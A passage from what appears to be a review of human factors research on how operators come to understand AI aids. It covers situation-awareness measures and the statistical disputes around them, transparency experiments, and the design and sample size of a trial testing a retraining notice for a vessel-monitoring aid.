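Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to beliefs. They asked people to estimate how many questions another agent had answered correctly, then inferred the ability and difficulty that would produce those estimates. Suppose an operator's estimates for the vessel aid fit a single ability of 0.85. On ships of average difficulty, which is zero on this scale, she expects the aid to be right 70% of the time, whatever their size. Another operator's estimates fit an ability of 2.9 for large ships and 0 for small boats, so at average difficulty she expects it to be right 95% of the time on large ships and 50% on small boats. Both operators could give the same estimate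 for a day of mixed traffic, but only the second knows that the aid is more likely to be wrong about small boats.

In the experiment, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another agent, which was an AI system for half of them and another person for the rest. The researchers chose AI models and people who scored about equally well on each topic, so any difference in the estimates came from the participants' beliefs. Participants received a bonus for accurate estimates of the other agent, and two-thirds of them saw the real scores after each set.

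Without this feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. With it, they adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. When the other agent scored about three points below the average participant, participants ended up predicting similar scores for it and for themselves, largely because feedback barely changed their view of their own performance.

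To find out whether people had noticed strengths and weaknesses, Kelly and colleagues compared a model with one ability to a model with a separate ability for each of the four topics. They fitted both to the earlier sets and tested them on each person's last four sets. For the AI, the four-ability model was only slightly better than the one-ability model. Their average log-likelihoods were −1.72 and −1.82, compared with −2.56 for random guessing. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 18%, 16% and 8% for the estimates that people actually made.

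People had therefore formed some idea of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but they expected its abilities on different topics to be more closely linked than a person's. After low scores, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, even those where they were already underestimating it. By the last round, their estimates still varied less between topics than the AI's actual performance did. This is another reason to give operators separate accuracy figures for large ships and small boats.

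The participants were not experts, the task was trivia, and the AI systems were early language models that did not learn during the experiment. People who have used newer systems may start with different expectations. The method also needs many estimates from each person. For a routine check of whether operators know how the automation performs on small boats, it would be simpler to compare their predictions for small boats and large ships. Item response theory is more useful in research, when an evaluator wants to know whether feedback has helped people understand the machine in more detail or just raised their opinion of it.

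### Whether awareness scores predict performance

Better scores on measures of situation awareness matter mainly if they go with better performance. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) examined evidence on two such measures, SAGAT and SPAM. The National Academies committee cites the review for 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, report that it did so in 89% of studies, with an average correlation of 0.46. That is fairly strong for research on human performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation suggests that differences in awareness are associated with about 21% of the variation in performance.

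Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object to how Endsley calculated these figures. Endsley scored a paper as fully predictive if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, even if the others were not. Most papers reported several correlations. With 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has about a 41% chance of being significant. With three independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 80%. A large share of papers can therefore count as predictive even when the true correlation is modest.

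The average of 0.46 has a related problem, because Endsley included only correlations that were significant or close to it. In small studies only large correlations reach significance, so this selection guarantees a high average. Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, and the average fell to 0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in performance. Even this may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned 139 further results without giving figures, often saying only that they were not significant.

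In a broader search, Bakdash (2021) found 678 correlations between awareness and performance in 77 papers, with an average of 0.26. Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness scores may not predict performance in some settings.

Endsley and Sasangohar reply that this work ignores the logical links between particular aspects of awareness and particular aspects of performance. They have a point. Knowing which radar feed is down should help the operator decide which verdicts to check, but it has no obvious effect on how fast she writes reports, so averaging the two correlations would hide a real effect. But an evaluator has to choose the relevant pairs before seeing the results, because choosing them by whether they turned out significant makes the theory almost impossible to disprove. Endsley and Sasangohar repeat the 0.46 without addressing this problem, so it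 is safer to rely on the lower figures.

The dispute also weakens the case for SAGAT. Its 94% sensitivity comes from the same review, and Bakdash and colleagues note that Endsley scored sensitivity by the same at-least-one rule. They add that the review treated a non-significant effect of freezes on performance as no effect. SAGAT is still probably the better choice in a simulator, because operators can't put off its questions and their answers can be verified, but its advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest.

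Other critics doubt that situation awareness is a distinct thing. Moens and colleagues quote one who calls it "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Endsley and Sasangohar cite a 2008 paper by Parasuraman, Wickens and Sheridan as an answer to an earlier criticism of this kind. A designer can use a result such as "Eighteen of 20 operators knew which ships the new version had marked as rare" without settling whether to call that knowledge situation awareness.

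### Whether a better mental model helps

The strongest evidence here for mental-model tests comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver’s Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020). Carney and colleagues compared their car owners against this earlier study. Half of its 78 experienced drivers had strong mental models of adaptive cruise control, and half had weak ones. Before driving in the simulator, the strong group scored 93% on a test of the system's functions and limits, and the weak group scored 66%.

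On the road, the cruise control failed to respond to a work zone, a vehicle positioned off-centre in the lane and a slow motorcycle. Among drivers who switched the system off, those in the weak group did so later in all three events and came much closer to the object. They also had more collisions, though there were few overall. Drivers with higher test scores tended to respond faster. The motorcycle event was the only one in which the strong group was more likely to switch the system off at all, so counting interventions without timing them would have missed most of the difference between the groups.

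In *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues think the weak group was slower because these drivers were unsure what the system would do. That is plausible, but the groups differed in screening as well as training, so the strong group may also have had more practice with cruise control or been more careful. The study shows that a mental-model test can identify people who will respond late, but it is weaker evidence that raising someone's score would make that person respond sooner.

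In another event, the cruise control did begin to slow down for a slow vehicle ahead. The strong group was more likely to switch it off here too. They may have been sensibly cautious, or they may have taken over when they didn't need to. Knowing a machine's limits could lead operators to expect failures in situations it can handle, so a performance test should include such situations and record how often people intervene.

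## Testing whether the feedback helps

Suppose an evaluator finds that 18 of 20 operators know that version 5 of the vessel aid makes new mistakes on large ships at anchor. The notice about the new version may have taught them this, but they could also have worked it out from the aid's results or heard it from a colleague. To find out what the notice contributed, the evaluator has to compare these operators with others who did the same work without getting the notice.

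### A trial of the retraining notice

The steps below would test the notice in a simulator. The example is invented, but the same order would suit most kinds of learning feedback.

1. Choose the comparison. One group will get the full notice, which tells operators to check every verdict on a large ship at anchor. The other will get a short notice, which says only that version 5 replaces version 4 and is right more often.
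2. Assign operators at random. A computer picks who gets which notice, drawing separately from experienced operators and newcomers so that both groups contain similar numbers of each.
3. Train everybody in the same way. Operators practise with version 4 until they pass a test of what it does well and badly.
4. Run normal cases. Operators handle 100 ships with version 4 and learn each outcome.
5. Stage some failures. A radar feed fails once with a warning and once without, and the display also gives one false warning.
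6. Change the machine. Version 5 takes over at the same point for both groups, and each operator reads her notice. The ships that follow include some that only version 4 got right, some that only version 5 gets right, and some on which the versions agree.
7. Compare the groups. Before and after the change, operators predict the aid's successes on new ships, answer questions about the situation during freezes, and rate their workload. The evaluator also counts the wrong verdicts they accept and the unnecessary checks they make.

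Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did.

Comparing the full notice with the short one tests whether the specific advice helps. If the second group got no notice, a better result with the full notice might only mean that it helps to know something has changed. Adding a third group with no notice would test both effects, but the trial would need 50% more people.

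The normal cases give operators time to form habits around version 4 that the update can then disrupt. Ten minutes of use would be too short. The evaluator should also analyse the first ships after the change separately, because operators may recover by themselves, as workers did in the box-sorting game. If the full notice spares operators 20 ships of trial and error, an average over the next 200 ships would hide most of the benefit.

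Before the trial, the evaluator should name one main result, such as how many newly wrong verdicts operators accept, because testing many measures makes a false positive more likely. With 12 independent measures tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, even if the two notices work equally well.

### How many operators to test

Suppose operators with the short notice accept an average of 6 out of 12 newly wrong verdicts, with a standard deviation of 3. If the full notice lowers the average to 4.5, the difference is half a standard deviation. The number of people needed to detect a difference is roughly:

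people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With d at 0.5, the formula gives 63 per group. A more exact calculation gives 64, or 128 in total.

| Operators per group | Smallest difference with 80% power | The same difference in verdicts, out of 12 |
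|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 standard deviations | 4.0 |
| 15 | 1.1 standard deviations | 3.2 |
| 20 | 0.9 standard deviations | 2.7 |
| 64 | 0.5 standard deviations | 1.5 |

With ten people per group, the trial would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the improvement from 6 to 4.5. The groups would have to differ by about 0.94 standard deviations to reach significance, so a significant result would show an improvement nearly twice the true one, or larger. Bakdash and colleagues objected to averages of significant correlations for the same reason.

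Having each operator use both displays takes far fewer people. If operators' scores on the two displays correlate at 0.5, 34 operators are enough in total. But the design works only if operators forget what they learned from the first display before they use the second. Someone who has read that anchored ships are now a problem will still know it when she gets the short notice. This rules out the design for most tests of mental models, because they are meant to measure lasting knowledge.

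### Seventeen studies that disagree

Most trials of feedback to operators have tested transparency in general, without any machine learning. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed experiments published from 2000 to January 2021 that compared more and less transparent displays in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17, about half of them military. The nine that measured situation awareness found that greater transparency either improved it or had no effect.

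The results depended partly on what people had to do.

| Operator's task | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the machine's proposals | 6 | Three found better decisions; results on speed were mixed | No change | One study, in which SAGAT found an improvement and SART did not |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower | Improved or unchanged |
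| Only monitor | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Improved or unchanged |

Three of the experiments, all by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators, suggest that display layout matters too. In the first two, the control room screens showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled. Operators responded faster, noticed more problems and reported less workload. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where the automation also explained why equipment had failed. In the third, an agent ran the whole plant, and separate displays showed what the agent was doing. Situation awareness and workload did not change, and operators detected fewer problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant. That is plausible, but the automation also differed in the third experiment, so the layout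 may not be the cause.

A count of improvements and null results is hard to interpret. Transparency might have a moderate benefit in every job, which small studies often miss, or it might help in some jobs and do nothing in others. The samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and some papers reported so few statistics that the reviewers could not pool the results. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task. All 17 added information cumulatively, so the most transparent display included everything the others showed. The studies therefore can't show whether an operator would do as well with the machine's reasons alone.

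### Whether the information fills a gap

One explanation for the disagreement is that operators benefit only from information they can use and do not already have. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence for this, in two experiments based on the SAT model.

In the first study, 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while looking out for threats on camera feeds and answering messages. Over three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours to avoid hazards such as fog. Six of the suggestions were wrong, and participants could find this out from their commander's messages, such as news that a hazard had cleared. Everyone had to score at least 90% on a training test before starting. The researchers then randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader's messages.

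| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | People who accepted none, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested detour only | 3.25 | 2 |
| Detour and the reason for it | 1.14 | 9 |
| Detour, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 6 |

Giving a reason cut the wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, but adding the age of the information undid most of the benefit. Wright and colleagues had predicted that the third version would do worse than the second, so the pattern is less likely to be due to chance. They think the ages were ambiguous. If RoboLeader's report of fog is six hours old, the fog may or may not still be there, so an operator can't tell from the age what to do. The same could happen with the vessel aid if its display put the date of the last retraining beside every flag.

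In the second experiment, participants could also see hazards on the proposed detour, and RoboLeader's reasons had little effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions. Participants could probably judge more of the suggestions for themselves, so the reasons would have added less information.

Redundant explanations may also be why a maintenance study found no significant effect. In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) gave 24 chemical engineering students an aid that estimated whether parts of a hydraulic system were working, slightly faulty or broken. Each student used four displays. One showed no reasoning, one showed how much weight the aid gave to each sensor reading, one showed its if-then rules, and one showed both. Which display they used made no significant difference to accuracy, reliance, trust, workload or response time.

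However, the researchers had already taught the students to work out the answer without the aid's reasoning, by reading five values, comparing each with a threshold and averaging the resulting probabilities. A student who did this correctly could catch a wrong estimate on any of the displays. Explanations might help more in jobs where the operator can't redo the machine's work, which is usually why the machine is used.

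### Novices, experts and workload

Expertise is another possible explanation, since an expert may already know what a display shows. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found signs of this in the video game Minecraft, where a person and a software robot worked together to build a house. The robot collected materials and crafted parts. The person did all the building and could also collect materials.

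Their first study tested whether explanations improved situation awareness. Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays, and answered questions when play paused every two minutes. One display had no explanation, one had a short phrase stating the robot's current decision, and one had a decision tree showing the rules behind it. People answered questions about what was happening (level 1) equally well with all three displays. Both explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions (level 2), but only the decision tree helped them predict its behaviour (level 3).

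In the second study, 30 people built the house with the robot, once with each display. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices" according to how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the decision tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about what they were doing as well as its own plans.

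The display that improved situation awareness most in the first study did not speed up either group in the second. The two studies had different participants, and those in the first only watched. Someone who has to place blocks may not have time to read a decision tree. Participants still rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one without explanations, so an evaluator who relied on ratings would have chosen the wrong display.

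The difference between novices and experts needs confirming. The researchers divided the participants only after noticing two clusters in the building times, and the experts' slowdown was only just significant (p ≈ 0.04). Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. A trial comparing the benefit to newcomers with the benefit to experienced operators would need about 512 people to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, four times as many as it would need to detect an overall benefit of that size.

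Paleja and colleagues think that experts lost time by paying attention to explanations they did not need. This is a reasonable guess, but their paper does not report a significant difference in workload, which participants rated on the NASA-TLX. Only two of the 17 studies in the review found that transparency increased workload, one using ratings and the other using how long people's eyes rested on the display. A questionnaire at the end of a task may miss a few seconds of distraction at a bad moment, so an evaluator should also record where operators look and how fast they respond.

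### Measures that hide a difference

A display can also help without improving the evaluator's chosen score. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had people decide whether to go ahead with each of ten Mars probe landings, with advice from an AI recommender. Some participants could see the satellite positions, weather and entry angle behind the advice, while others saw only charts of the proposed landing. Everyone decided once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterward. Ninety people worked with an AI that was always right, and another 90 with one that was right 60% of the time and failed in a particular kind of weather.

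With the perfect AI, people who saw the extra information made better first decisions. They agreed with the AI 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for people who didn't see it. But after seeing the AI's advice, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. An evaluator who tested only a perfect AI and looked only at final decisions would have concluded that the information didn't help.

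With the less accurate AI, the information made people significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. It had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the AI overall. Both results can be true because overall agreement counts right and wrong advice together. Suppose the AI is right about six landings and wrong about four. One person follows five of the right recommendations and three of the wrong ones, and another follows all six right ones and two wrong ones. Both agree with the AI eight times, but the first makes six correct decisions and the second makes eight.

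Srivastava and colleagues treat agreement with the AI as a measure of "shared situation awareness", but agreement doesn't show this when the AI is wrong. They also conclude that the information improved people's mental models of the AI. However, someone who can see a dust storm may reject a landing because of the storm, without having noticed that the AI fails in such weather. Asking participants directly when the AI fails would show whether they had noticed. Participants who saw the information also reported more effort and mental demand.

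The choice of which questions to score can also hide a difference. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) showed 45 students a map on which a ground robot travelled with soldiers. One group of 15 saw the robot's current resources, such as its battery. A second group also saw zones where the terrain, shelling or radio conditions were good or bad. A third saw all of this plus predictions and uncertainty. The table gives the average scores on some of the questions the students answered during the task.

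| Question | Resources only | Resources and zones | Resources, zones and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Average of the four questions used to compare all groups | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| What type of hazard did the robot last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why did the robot lose resources? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

The researchers left the last two questions out of the comparison because the first group's display did not show the answers. On the four questions used, a combined test was significant (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly. Workload did not differ either. The researchers still claim partial support for the idea that situation awareness rose with transparency, although the averages hardly changed.

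Leaving the questions out was fair to the first group, but those questions were the most likely to show a benefit. Including them would have made the test too easy, since people who can see a hazard zone can name it. Participants in this study only watched and answered questions. A better test would have them make a decision that depends on the zones, such as whether to reroute the robot. The third group also seems to have ignored its extra information. When asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 named the current resources and none named the predictions.

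In the maintenance study, students saw only two wrong estimates with each display, so a student's score for catching them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The odds of rejecting a wrong estimate were 1.43 times as high with the sensor weights as without any reasoning, but Rajabiyazdi and colleagues' standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 3.4. The weights could therefore have made students considerably worse at catching errors or more than tripled their odds of catching them. The weights' advantage in overall accuracy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The paper also gives a p-value of 0.66 for a difference in confidence, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.06, so 0.66 may be a typo. These results are weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

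### Which explanations hold up

Small samples explain many of the null results. With 15 people per group, Boyce and colleagues had about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and they suggest treating their experiment as a pilot study. Small samples are a less convincing explanation for the three cases where performance got worse, because chance could have produced one of them but probably not all three. People did worse with RoboLeader's third message than with its second, the nuclear operators missed more problems with separate displays, and the Minecraft experts slowed down.

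The idea that feedback has to fill a gap in what operators know fits more of the evidence. It explains why RoboLeader's reasons helped when participants knew little about the route but hardly mattered when they knew more, and why engineering students did not benefit from reasoning they did not need. It may also explain the results for novices and experts, since experts have fewer gaps. However, researchers can fit the idea to almost any result afterwards, because they can always say that people did not need a display that failed. To test the idea, an evaluator would have to ask operators before the trial what they know and predict from their answers who will benefit.

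This would be fairly easy for the retraining notice. No operator can know which mistakes version 5 will make before it arrives, so everyone starts with the same gap in knowledge. Operators who quickly find the pattern from results would gain less from the notice than those who rarely see an anchored ship.

### Testing feedback about learning

None of the experiments above varied what people were told about a machine's learning. RoboLeader followed a script, and Srivastava and colleagues fixed their AI's answers in advance. The maintenance aid was derived from a trained model, but it did not learn during the experiment. The Minecraft robot comes closest to a changing machine, because its rules changed over five phases of building and the display showed the current rules. But the researchers wrote all the rules by hand and report no test of whether people noticed the changes.

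*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested how to present information rather than what to say about learning. People monitoring ground and aerial vehicles rated their situation awareness higher with touch feedback, with or without a visual display, than with a visual display alone. Their workload did not increase. The awareness ratings came from SART, a self-rating questionnaire, so they show that people felt more aware, not that they knew more.

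A few experiments have varied learning feedback, including Habibian and colleagues' chair-assembly study, Richter and colleagues' puzzle lessons and Solomon and colleagues' side-by-side demonstrations. They measured how well people taught a machine or chose between two versions of it. They did not test whether an operator with other work to do would keep track of a machine that somebody else had retrained, as surveillance operators must.

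Periodic retraining makes such a trial easier to run. Each new version makes different mistakes, so an operator can't predict where version 6 will go wrong from what she knows about version 5. Each operator can therefore get the full notice for one version and the short notice for the next, in random order, so an organization with only 34 operators could run the trial. Operators might still learn from the first full notice to look for new weaknesses, so the evaluator should check whether the order affected the results. The trial should take place in the simulator, because an organization that knows where a new version fails can't reasonably keep that from half of the people using it at sea.
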